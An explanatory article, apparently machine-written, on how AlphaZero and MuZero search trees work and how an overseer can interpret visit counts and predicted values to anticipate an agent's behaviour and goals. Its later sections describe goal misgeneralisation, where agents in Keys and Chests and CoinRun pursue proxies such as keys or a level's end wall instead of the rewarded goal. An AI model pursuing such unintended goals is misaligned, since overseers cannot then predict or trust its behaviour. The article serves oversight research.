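# What search trees and value estimates reveal about AlphaZero and MuZero agents

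## How AlphaZero and MuZero build a search tree

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from the artificial intelligence company DeepMind. AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It learned each game by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. MuZero, introduced a year later in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), was not given the rules. It learned its own model of each game, matched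 AlphaZero at the board games, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

AlphaZero and MuZero choose each action by building a search tree, a branching record of the action sequences the agent considered before that decision. Each branch stores a few numbers, including how often the search tried it and how much reward the agent predicts from it. An overseer, meaning a person or system that inspects an agent's records to judge what it is about to do and why, can read these numbers before the agent acts. How the search produced a number determines what it is evidence of.

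### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a series of steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and gives back a reward, which is a single number. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) defines the agent's task as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. This weighted sum is called the discounted return.

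A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows a given policy. In chess, shogi and Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win) and γ is 1, so the value of a position is the expected result. Atari games award points during play. DeepMind set γ to 0.997 for them, so a point about 230 decisions away counts half as much as an immediate one.

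Both programs contain a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a policy prior and a network value. The policy prior is an estimate, made before any search, of how likely each action is to be chosen. The network value is a prediction of future reward from that state. *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser, 2020), a plain-language account of the algorithm by the MuZero paper's lead author, compares the policy prior to a human player's first idea of a good move after a quick glance at the board.

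### One simulation, from the root and back

The search algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search. It consists of simulations, each of which is one pass down the tree to a new node and then back up to update the numbers along the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The words "Monte Carlo" are a leftover from older Go programs, which judged a position by a rollout: they played random moves to the end of the game and looked at who won. AlphaZero and MuZero play nothing out. They stop at the new node and take the network value there instead. (Usage varies. Oh applies "rollout" to any sequence that a model imagines.)

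For each action a at each node s, the tree stores a visit count N(s, a), the number of simulations that took the action; a policy prior P(s, a); and a search value Q(s, a), the average of the returns backed up from those simulations. A MuZero tree also stores the state that the action leads to and a predicted reward for the action.

A simulation begins at the root, the node for the present situation. At every node it takes the action with the highest score under a formula called pUCT, for "probabilistic upper confidence tree":

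score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · (c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂))

N(s) is the sum of the visit counts of all the actions at the node, and the constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19652. The score is the search value plus a bonus, which is large for an action with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits that action more.

Suppose that 16 simulations have continued from a node with three actions. Action A has 12 visits, a prior of 0.3 and a search value of 0.6. Action B has 4 visits, a prior of 0.6 and a search value of 0.5. Action C has a prior of 0.1 and no visits, so its value counts as 0. The scores are 0.72 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.50 for C. The next simulation therefore goes through B, although A has a higher search value so far.

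The logarithm hardly matters in a search of ordinary length. After 800 simulations, it raises the factor at the root only from 1.25 to 1.29. After a million simulations, the factor would reach about 5.2, so the bonus would count for more relative to the search value. *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), from a course at Charles University in Prague, gives the same formula and constants for AlphaZero. It adds that DeepMind offered no experiments to support the constants and never explained why it modified the older formula.

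Taken literally, the formula gives every action at a new node a score of 0, because N(s) is still 0. DeepMind's pseudocode, in a copy posted by a GitHub user, avoids this tie by counting the visit that created the node (ipsec, *MuZero pseudocode*). The search then first chooses the action with the highest prior.

Adding a value to a bonus made of probabilities only works if the two are of similar size. Board games pose no difficulty here, since results lie between −1 and 1. Atari scores do: Schrittwieser notes that a game of Pong yields at most 21 points and a game of Atlantis over a million. MuZero therefore puts a rescaled search value into the formula,

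scaled Q = (Q − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the smallest and largest search values found in the tree up to that moment. If the values in a tree run from 3.0 to 4.2, an action with Q = 3.66 gets a scaled value of 0.55. If one later simulation turns up a value of 9.0 somewhere else in the tree, the same action drops to 0.11, with nothing about the action itself having changed. An overseer who wants to compare one move with another should log Q before scaling. The zero for an untried action is also a zero on this scale, so until some simulation tries the action, the search scores it as if it were as bad as the worst thing in the tree.

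The descent ends when the simulation takes an action that doesn't yet lead to a node, and the search adds one there. In AlphaZero, a simulator applies the move and produces the next board. In MuZero, the network computes the next state and a reward. In both, the network then supplies a value for the new node and priors for the actions that lead from it, whose visit counts all start at 0. A MuZero tree has 801 nodes after 800 simulations, counting the root, and an Atari tree has 51 after 50 simulations. AlphaZero can have fewer because simulations that reach a finished game don't add a node.

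What remains is the backup, which carries the result up to the root. Take an imagined path (a sequence of actions and predicted states inside the tree) with two steps. The action at the root earns a predicted reward of 0, the action after it earns 1, and the new node at the bottom has a network value of 4. With γ = 0.9 the return for the root action is

0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 4 = 0 + 0.9 + 3.24 = 4.14.

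If the root action already had three visits with a mean return of 3.5, its search value becomes (3 × 3.5 + 4.14) / 4 = 3.66, and its visit count becomes 4. The later action's return is counted from the state where that action is taken, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. In a two-player game, the backup also flips the sign of the value between the two players' nodes, because a win for one player is a loss for the other.

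The return for an action includes that action's reward, but the backup equations printed in the MuZero paper leave it out. Followed literally, they would credit the root action with 4.6, the return from the state after it. *MuZero Intuition* gives the correct form, in which an action's score starts from its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. MuZero's pseudocode computes the same sum, as does *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), which covers a later version that handles games of chance. In both programs, the average stored at a node excludes the reward for reaching it, and the search adds that reward only when it computes a score. In the example, the stored average would be 4.07, while the search value is 3.66. Anyone who logs the stored average has to multiply it by γ and add the reward to obtain Q.

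### From visit counts to an action

When the last simulation is done, the agent acts on the visit counts at the root and not directly on the values. The probability of each action is

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ N(b)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all actions b at the root. T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited action. Suppose 50 simulations have split 30, 15 and 5 among three actions. At T = 1 the probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At T = 0.5 they are 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at T = 0.25 the leading action has 94 per cent. As T approaches 0 the agent always takes the most visited action.

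In Atari, DeepMind used T = 1 for the first half of training, 0.5 for the next quarter and 0.25 for the last. In board games, the agent samples at T = 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, then plays the most visited move. A DeepMind employee also listed the 30 sampling moves, the 800 simulations and the formula's constants as AlphaZero settings in *Alphazero news*, a thread on a computer chess forum.

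Before each self-play search during training, the program mixes random noise into every prior at the root, with a weight of 75 per cent on the original prior and 25 per cent on the noise, so that the search also tries moves with low priors. Root priors logged after this step are therefore not the network's own output.

### The model that MuZero learns

Everything so far needs some way to get from a state and an action to the next state. AlphaZero has the rules of the game for this. MuZero has three learned functions, which together form one network:

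- The representation function h turns the observations so far into the root state: s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a state and an action and returns a reward and the next state: rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
- The prediction function f takes a state and returns a policy prior and a network value: pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ).

The function h receives real observations, which are the last 8 board positions in Go, the last 100 in chess (so that the network can predict draws correctly), and the last 32 screen images and actions in Atari. The search uses no observations after the root. Instead, the dynamics function g computes each later state from the previous state and an action, which is called unrolling the model. Because g is deterministic, a given state and action always lead to the same next state, and the tree has no branches for chance events.

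The states s₀, s₁ and so on are hidden states, which are vectors of numbers inside the network. A hidden state has 256 layers. In board games each layer has the dimensions of the board, which makes 92,416 numbers for a Go position and 16,384 for a chess position. In Atari each layer is a 6 by 6 grid, which makes 9,216 numbers. Training does not require these numbers to describe a board or a screen. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), the *Nature* version of the paper, states that the hidden state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

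Training gives the hidden states whatever content they have. The agent plays games and stores them. For each step it keeps the observation, the action, the reward, the root visit counts and the search value at the root. The stored games reflect the agent's behaviour policy, which is the way it in fact acts, search included. The training program then picks a step t from a stored game, feeds the real observations up to t into h, and unrolls the model for K = 5 steps along the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares the network's outputs with what the game record holds for that moment:

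loss = Σ policy loss(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) + Σ value loss(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + Σ reward loss(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + c‖θ‖²

The sums over policy and value run from k = 0 to 5. The sum over rewards starts at k = 1, because no action has led to the root. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

MuZero has three training targets. The reward target u is the reward the agent observed. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the discounted search value ten steps later. The policy target π is the distribution of root visit counts from the search the agent ran at that point in the game. In *MuZero*, a summary on DeepMind's website, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) phrase these as everyday questions: how good was the last action, how good is the current position, and which action is best?

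MuZero's model predicts a policy as well as reward and value, and descriptions that omit the policy give a wrong idea of what the hidden state has to contain. To reproduce the search's visit counts, the network has to keep information that distinguishes moves, even when their expected scores are the same. The omission matters more in board games, where DeepMind drops the reward loss because no reward arrives before the end, leaving value and policy as the only targets.

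The policy target comes from a search that relies on the network, so the network learns to imitate an improved version of itself. Schrittwieser explained in a reply to a reader of his blog that the search combines many value estimates, which makes its policy better than the prior it started from. AlphaZero learns in the same way, from the outcome of each game and the visit counts of each search. Its loss is (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖², with no reward term and no unrolling, because it has no model to learn.

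### Where AlphaZero applies the rules and MuZero does not

AlphaZero and MuZero search in almost the same way, but they get the facts of the game from different sources. Schrittwieser and colleagues identify three places where AlphaZero uses the rules and MuZero relies on its network.

AlphaZero uses a simulator to carry out each move, so every node is a position those moves would produce in the real game. MuZero uses its dynamics function to produce the next hidden state, and nothing checks that state against the game.

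AlphaZero also uses the simulator to find the legal moves at every node, and removes the rest from the priors. MuZero does this only at the root, where the environment provides the list. Below the root, all actions are available at every node, which in shogi means 11,259 actions. DeepMind relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves a prior close to zero, since they never occur in the games it trains on, but the search can still select them.

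AlphaZero and MuZero also handle the end of a game differently. When AlphaZero's search reaches a checkmate, it goes no deeper and uses the true result instead of the network's value. MuZero's search isn't told when a game is over, so it can continue past the end. To make this harmless, training treats a finished game as a state that never changes and gives no further reward, and the pseudocode sets the value target there to 0. A MuZero tree can therefore contain nodes that match no position in any legal game, either because an illegal move led to them or because the game had already ended.

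### What there is to log

Silver and colleagues published a picture of one AlphaZero search tree from a game against Stockfish. It shows the ten most visited positions, each with its value and share of the visits, after 100 simulations, 1,000, and so on up to a million. The search considers the pawn move c6, and the program eventually plays d5. Each node is a chess position, so anyone who knows the game can set it up on a board. A MuZero tree drawn the same way would show the moves and numbers but no board positions.

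An overseer who wants a record of the search tree has to collect it while the search runs, because the pseudocode builds a new tree for each move and saves only the root's visit shares and search value. Nodes also don't store the network's value estimate separately. The program adds it directly to a running sum, so a logger must record it when the node is created.

| Item at each node | AlphaZero | MuZero |
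|---|---|---|
| State | A real game position | A hidden state; only the root is computed from real observations |
| Visit count of each action | Yes | Yes |
| Policy prior of each action | Yes, for legal moves only | Yes, for all actions below the root and for legal ones at the root |
| Network value | Expected result of the game, from −1 to 1 | Expected result in board games; discounted future reward in Atari |
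| Search value of each action | Average result carried back | Average return carried back, including the action's own reward; a rescaled copy serves for selection |
| Reward of each step | None before the end of the game | A prediction in Atari; an output without a training target in board games |
| List of legal moves | Yes, from the rules | At the root only |
| Whether the game is over | Yes, with the true result | No |

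## What a visit count measures

A visit count is the number of simulations that went through an action. Dividing the counts at a node by their total gives the visit distribution. If 600 of 800 simulations began with the same move, that move has a visit share of 75 per cent. When the agent acts at temperature 1, it plays each move with a probability equal to its visit share. Three other common readings of visit counts can mislead.

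A move's visit share is the fraction of simulations that chose it, not its probability of success. The predicted result is the search value. In a chess position with only one legal move, every simulation takes that move, even if the player is then checkmated. If ten moves all win, the search may spread its visits among them, so a winning move can have a small share.

Reading the count as a degree of confidence is more defensible, because the average of N independent, unbiased samples has a variance proportional to 1/N. If each visit were such a sample, an action with 400 visits would have half the standard error of an action with 100. But the visits all rely on the same network, so if it overrates some kind of position, more visits to similar positions repeat the error. The search also sends its later simulations where earlier returns were high. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren,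 Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a winner's curse: an action is the most visited partly because its early estimates looked good, and the resulting bias does not shrink like 1/N.

Visit counts hold some information about precision. Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant of AlphaZero, used one certainty setting for all the actions at a node. Oren and colleagues replaced it with a separate variance for each action, proportional to 1/N, where N is the action's visit count. On a 9 by 9 Go board, the modified program finished training 107.8 Elo points ahead of the original on average over five runs, equivalent to winning about 65 per cent of games against it. So 1/N is useful for weighing one action's estimate against another's, but it doesn't give an overseer an error margin, because it leaves out the errors that all the visits share.

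The most visited action often has the highest search value, but the policy prior can cause a lower-value action to get the most visits, so visit counts don't reliably rank the actions by value.

### The policy that the counts approach

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the visit distribution approximates. They write it with one extra visit for each action, to avoid dividing by zero:

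π̂(a) = (1 + N(a)) / (|A| + N)

Here N is the total of the visit counts N(a) at the node, and |A| is the number of actions. As the search goes on, π̂ follows the policy π̄ that solves this problem:

π̄ = the y that maximizes Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

The variable y is any candidate policy, meaning any set of action probabilities that add up to 1. The first term is the average search value the agent would get by choosing actions with those probabilities. Maximizing this term alone would put all the probability on the action with the highest Q.

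The second term penalizes departures from the prior P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a)), which is zero when y equals P. It grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any action with P(a) > 0, so π̄ always gives such actions some probability. The larger the weight λ, the more search value is needed to justify a given departure from the prior. The constant c is the exploration constant in the pUCT formula, about 1.25 in MuZero, ignoring the slowly growing logarithmic term.

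The solution is

π̄(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number, larger than every Q, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action gets a large share by having a high prior, a search value close to α, or both.

DeepMind did not design the search to solve this problem. Grill and colleagues describe the pUCT formula as handcrafted, and they prove that it always selects an action whose visit share is no larger than its share in π̄. If π̄ stayed fixed, no action's visit share could differ from its share in π̄ by more than (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N). With 50 simulations, that limit is under 2 percentage points for two actions, but 25 points for the 18 actions of Atari, which is a weak guarantee. In a real search, π̄ also changes, because every simulation changes the search values.

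Once N is much larger than |A|, λ is close to c/√N, so four times as many simulations halve the weight on the prior. The paper calls λ a decreasing function of N, but because of the extra visit per action, λ rises until N reaches |A| and falls only after that.

### One pair of actions at different budgets

Take a node with two actions. Action A has a prior of 0.9 and a search value of 0.50. Action B has a prior of 0.1 and a search value of 0.60. Let the search values stay fixed and let c be 1.25. Solving for π̄ gives these shares:

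| Simulations | λ | Share of A (the worse action) | Share of B (the better action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 81% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.088 | 64% | 36% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 11% | 89% |

Running the pUCT formula for 50 simulations gives action A 41 visits and action B 9. An agent that plays the most visited action would play A, although its search values favour B throughout. B needs about 396 simulations to match A's visit count.

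The same 41 and 9 visits can come from very different search values, depending on the priors. If both priors were 0.5, A would need a search value about 0.34 higher than B's to get 41 of the 50 visits. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, A gets 41 visits when its value is 0.10 lower than B's. An overseer who sees only "41 of 50" can't tell which action the search rated higher, so the log also has to include the priors and the number of simulations.

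In these formulas, N is the number of visits that continue past a given node, which for most nodes is far below the total search budget. A node with 50 such visits, deep in a tree of 800 simulations, has the same λ as a 50-simulation search. Visit counts deep in a tree therefore depend on the prior much more than counts at the root do.

The search also never stops visiting the worse action. In the example, A's count grows from 41 to about 300 and then to about 1,100, while its share falls. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines that pay either +1 or −1. They pay +1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the prior gives them equal probability. The worse machine's share of the visits shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. A long search can therefore leave hundreds of visits on an action that it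 has consistently valued below another, and those visits don't mean the agent is still undecided.

### Why counts lag at small budgets

The example held the search values fixed. In practice they change during the search, and Grill and colleagues give three reasons why the counts are a poor substitute for π̄ when there are few simulations.

First, visit counts change slowly after the search finds something new. Suppose that after 600 of 800 simulations, move A has 500 visits and move B has 100, and the search then finds a strong reply that makes A a bad move. Even if all the remaining simulations go to B, A still finishes ahead, with 500 visits to B's 300. A policy computed from the search values would shift as soon as those values did.

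Counts are also whole numbers. With 5 simulations, every visit share is a multiple of 20%, so the visit distribution cannot represent a 70 to 30 preference.

The remaining reason is that training can reinforce a lack of visits. The network learns its prior from the visit distribution, so an action without visits gets a target of zero, even if it is a good one. Since pUCT is deterministic, the search may need a large budget to try an action with a low prior even once. If the action goes unvisited, training lowers its prior further, which makes a visit in the next search even less likely.

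Grill and colleagues tested how much this matters with a scaled-down MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, averaging over eight training runs. They compared the usual version with one that computed π̄ from the search values and used it to search, act and train the prior. With 5 simulations per move, the π̄ version learned faster and ended with clearly higher scores, but from about 24 simulations upwards the two performed similarly. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from training the prior on π̄ instead of on visit counts, while at 50 it came from using π̄ inside the search. This fits the point about deep nodes, which still have few visits when the root has many.

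Visit counts can still be useful when the search budget is small. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned to play Ms. Pacman well with only 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 possible actions, although it scored much higher with more simulations.

### Noise and temperature in training logs

Counts from training games need extra care because DeepMind adds randomness in two places. One is the root priors, where added noise affects the counts regardless of what the network proposed. In the two-action example, suppose the noise puts 0.8 on B. With the usual weights, B's prior becomes 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275. After 50 simulations, B has about 42 per cent of the visits instead of 19, with no change in either search value. An overseer who compares these counts with the network's prior before noise was added would mistake the effect of the noise for a preference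 produced by the search.

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that the noise can also make the agent's policy worse, for instance when the network's prior was already optimal.

The other source of randomness is the temperature. If B has 9 visits and the other move has 41, an agent at T = 1 plays B 18 per cent of the time. A surprising move in an early training game may therefore be an ordinary draw from the counts rather than a move the search favoured. Readers can tell the difference only if the log records the temperature and the noisy priors for each move.

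### Searches in which counts mean something else

Everything so far applies to AlphaZero and MuZero as DeepMind first published them. Later versions use different search methods, so the same log field can hold a different quantity.

Danihelka and colleagues designed Gumbel MuZero to guarantee that, on average, the search picks an action at least as good as one drawn from the prior, provided that it evaluates the actions correctly. At the root, the program draws a random number g(a) for each action from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the prior, and keeps the actions with the highest sums (at most 16 in Go). This is equivalent to drawing that many different actions from the prior. A procedure called Sequential Halving then divides the simulations into rounds. In each round all remaining actions get equally many visits, and afterwards the program drops the half with the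 lower scores, where

score(a) = g(a) + log P(a) + (50 + largest visit count) · Q(a)

in board games, with Q scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent plays the action that survives.

*Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) uses this search to design chemical plants. It gives a schedule that divides 200 simulations into four rounds. The rounds have 16, 8, 4 and then 2 actions, and each action in a round gets 3, 6, 12 and then 28 simulations. At the end, eight actions have 3 visits, four have 9, two have 21 and two have 49. The count shows only how many rounds an action stayed in the search, so the runner-up has as many visits as the action the agent plays.

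In the two-action example, Gumbel MuZero would visit A and B 25 times each. A's advantage from the prior is log 9, or 2.2. B's advantage from its value is 75 × 0.10 = 7.5, so B would survive in about 99.5 per cent of searches. With the same numbers, MuZero visited A 41 times and B 9 times. Gumbel MuZero's result depends on the scale of the value term. In Atari the program multiplies that term by 0.1, and B would survive in only 19 per cent of searches.

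In the first 30 moves of a training game, however, Gumbel MuZero does sample its action in proportion to the visit counts, as MuZero does. It also keeps MuZero's selection formula below the root, so visit counts there mean the same thing as in MuZero. A variant, Full Gumbel MuZero, replaces that formula too, choosing actions below the root so that each action's share of visits matches an improved policy computed from the priors and values.

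On a 9 by 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned with 2. Researchers still build on the Gumbel method. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes how Gumbel AlphaZero plays the action that remains after the search eliminates the others, instead of sampling one from the visit counts. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) extends the search to continuous actions and notes that the promised improvement depends on reliable value estimates.

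Frankston and Howard go further and separate the visit counts from the values altogether. They observe that π̄ is essentially the policy at which all actions at a node have the same pUCT score. Their program, RMCTS, can therefore compute π̄ without the counts, using only the priors, the search values, the number of simulations and the constant c. It allocates simulations in advance, in proportion to the prior, then computes π̄ at each node from the bottom of the tree up to the root.

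In a small example from the RMCTS paper, going left from the root ends the game with a reward of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between rewards of −3 and 2. With equal priors and 1,003 simulations, left and right get 501 visits each, yet the final policy goes right with a probability of 98.4 per cent. Visit counts in RMCTS are proportional to the prior, apart from rounding, so all the information gained from the search is in the values.

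This design is fast because the network can evaluate all nodes at the same depth together. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations for each side, RMCTS lost to the standard search by an average of 4.0 discs. With 512 simulations, it won by 7.2 discs and still took 0.18 seconds per game, compared with 2.3 seconds for the standard search. Frankston and Howard tested RMCTS with AlphaZero-style programs, but note that it also applies to MuZero.

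### High, low and zero counts

For an agent with the original search, a high count at the root is good evidence of what the agent will do, because it acts on the counts. It is weaker evidence that the agent predicts a better result from that action than from the others. To compare the predicted results, an overseer can divide each action's visit share by its prior. By the solution for π̄, this ratio equals λ / (α − Q), so at any one node it rises with the search value. After 50 simulations in the two-action example, the ratio is 0.9 for A and 1.9 for B, so B ranks first, as it does by search value. If the ratios and the logged search values rank the actions differently, the values probably changed late in the search, or the counts are too small to have settled.

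A low count can come from a low value or from a low prior. If the search value is also low, the search tried the action and estimated that it was poor, though perhaps from only two or three network evaluations. At 50 simulations, B has a low count but a high search value, and the agent would have chosen it with a larger budget. An overseer can check whether another action is like B by running the search again from the same root with more simulations.

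An action with no visits has no search value, only the default of 0. In MuZero, its score is therefore c · P · √N, and the search doesn't try it until that score exceeds those of all the other actions. If some other action keeps a score above 0.6, an untried action needs a prior of about 7 per cent to be visited within 50 simulations, and about 1.7 per cent within 800. A count of zero at the root can also mean that the action is illegal or, in Gumbel MuZero, that it was not among those sampled at the start.

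An unvisited action may be the best one. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A search that spends two simulations on the two most probable actions finds only zeros, so the agent gets 0. Drawing an action straight from the prior would have given 0.2 on average. An overseer who sees a zero count at the root can conclude that the agent will not play that action on this turn, since both the original and the Gumbel search choose only among visited actions. But the zero is not evidence that the agent considered the action's consequences and rejected them, because the search never examined any.

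## What a predicted value says, and whether it shows what the agent wants

A value in the search tree is a forecast of reward. Training teaches the agent to act in ways that bring reward, so the values may indicate what the agent wants. How reliably they do so depends on which value an overseer reads and on what besides a goal could have made it high.

### Network value, search value and root value

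The network value v is the forecast for a single node, made without looking further ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues define what it should approximate:

vₖ ≈ E[uₜ₊ₖ₊₁ + γuₜ₊ₖ₊₂ + γ²uₜ₊ₖ₊₃ + … | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ]

The u terms are real rewards, the o terms are the observations so far, and the a terms are the actions that lead to the node. E is the average over what may happen next if the agent keeps acting as it does in practice, including using search. So v is a forecast of what the agent itself would collect from that node, which may be less than a better player could get.

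The network learns this behaviour from stored games, which for board games are the latest million self-play games, played by slightly older versions of the network. A value of 0.8 is therefore a forecast for a game against an opponent that plays like the agent, and it may be wrong against other opponents.

Forecasts also enter the training targets. If rewards in an Atari game arrive at a steady rate, the ten observed rewards in the value target make up only 3 per cent of the total, and an earlier forecast supplies the rest. In board games the target contains no forecast, but the value can still decide how a game ends. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run in which 80 per cent of the games had a rule that AlphaZero resigned once its expected score was 5 per cent or less. Only the 20 per cent of games played without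 this rule could show that such a position was sometimes worth more than AlphaZero expected.

The search value Q of an action averages the returns of every simulation that passes through it, including those that take worse continuations. Suppose 40 simulations pass through an action, of which 30 take a continuation that returns 1.0 and 10 take one that returns 0.2. Q is then 0.8, although the agent could get 1.0 by picking the better continuation. The gap shrinks as the search grows, because later simulations mostly take the better continuation.

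The root value is the average over all simulations, whichever action they began with. In the earlier example with two actions, A had 41 visits and a search value of 0.50, and B had 9 visits and a search value of 0.60. The root value is (41 × 0.50 + 9 × 0.60) / 50 = 0.518, which is not the forecast for either action. An overseer can find the agent's forecast for the action it is about to take in that action's search value.

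### Comparing values between nodes and trees

MuZero's selection formula scales search values using the smallest and largest values in the tree, so a scaled value has meaning only within its own tree. Suppose search values range from 2 to 4 at one moment of an Atari game, and an action with Q = 3.5 gets a scaled value of 0.75. Later in the game they range from 90 to 110, and an action with Q = 95 gets 0.25. The first action has the higher scaled value, although the predicted reward for the second is about 27 times as large. Differences between scaled values can't be compared across trees either, because a gap of 0.5 stands for 1 point in the first tree and 10 points in the second. The highest search value in a tree scales to 1 even when every option is terrible.

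Unscaled values are all measured in game points, but they count only the reward still to come. If a coin is worth 10 points and collecting it ends the level, the value is close to 10 one step before the coin and 0 one step after it. Ranking these two nodes by value would wrongly suggest that the agent prefers to avoid the coin. A fair comparison adds the rewards along each path to the value of the node at its end, with both discounted back to the root.

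### The argument from values to goals

With comparable numbers in hand, an overseer might reason as follows.

1. The agent chooses its actions by predicted value.
2. An overseer can read a predicted value at every node.
3. An agent that chooses by value prefers nodes with higher values to nodes with lower ones.
4. Whatever the preferred nodes have in common is what the agent wants.

If all of this were true, a large enough tree would reveal the agent's goal before the agent had done anything to pursue it.

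The agent chooses actions only partly by value, because the visit counts it acts on also depend on the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero still played Atari games well with a single simulation, which leaves the choice entirely to the prior. Values had shaped that prior during training, but they played no part in the decision.

The value at every node is easy to read, but it is harder to know what situation it describes, because MuZero's hidden states may not distinguish situations that differ only in ways that don't affect the reward.

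A predicted value depends on the agent's own future behaviour as well as on reward, which complicates the claim about preference. Suppose the best action in state X gives a reward of 10 and all the others give nothing, while state Y gives 8 for certain. An agent that samples its actions at a high temperature might pick the best action in X only 60 per cent of the time, so X has a value of 6, lower than Y's. At a lower temperature it might pick that action 94 per cent of the time, which raises X's value to 9.4, above Y's. The rewards are the same in both cases, and only the agent's reliability in choosing the best action in X has changed. For the same reason, a chess position that a perfect player would win can have a low value if the agent tends to misplay it.

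### Means and ends

Even when an agent stably prefers something, it may prefer it because it is useful rather than want it in itself. Keys and Chests, a maze game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), illustrates the difference. The agent received a reward for every chest it opened. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent received no reward for the keys themselves.

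The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. An agent that wanted only chests and an agent that wanted keys for their own sake would both give a higher value to a node with an extra key, so nothing in those mazes would distinguish them.

Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Their explanation is that collecting keys was easier to learn because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests, and the two went together in training.

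This evidence comes from behaviour, but an overseer could also use predicted values to test whether the agent wants keys only as a means to open chests. If so, holding a key should add nothing to the predicted value once no chest is left to open.

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps the skills it learned but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They distinguish this from a badly chosen reward, where the agent scores well by doing something its designers did not want. In that case, the agent's predicted values can be accurate. A misgeneralised goal makes the agent score badly in the new situation, so if its predicted values stay high, a log of each value and the reward that followed will show the gap.

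A reader can't tell from such a log whether the reward itself is wrong, even if the values are accurate. The values predict the reward that the training program computes, and nothing in the tree records what the designers intended.

### A policy and a value function with different goals

The argument also depends on the agent having one goal, which its values and its choices share. Langosco and colleagues found a counterexample in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

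The agent had an actor, which is a policy, and a critic, which predicts value. During training, the actor learns to take actions that lead to states with high predicted value. Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's values for them. The values were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and a coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also computed which parts of the image most influenced the value. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin.

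To test whether the actor and the critic had learned the same wrong goal, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's value peaked when the agent was just left of the wall and fell once it had gone through. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Instead of learning to seek the coin, the critic had learned to rate the wall highly and the actor had learned to move right.

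An overseer who read only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour every time. But Langosco and colleagues tested agents without search, whose critic does not affect their actions after training. AlphaZero and MuZero use the value in every decision. If the prior favoured running on and the values favoured stopping at the wall, an agent with the same network could run through the wall after a short search and stop at it after a long one, because a longer search gives less weight to the prior. This prediction follows from the selection formula, but nobody has reported testing it in MuZero.

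MuZero's prior also imitates the outcome of searches that use the values, which should keep the prior and the values closer together, though how much closer is uncertain. The CoinRun actor learned from its critic too, and the two diverged as soon as the levels changed.

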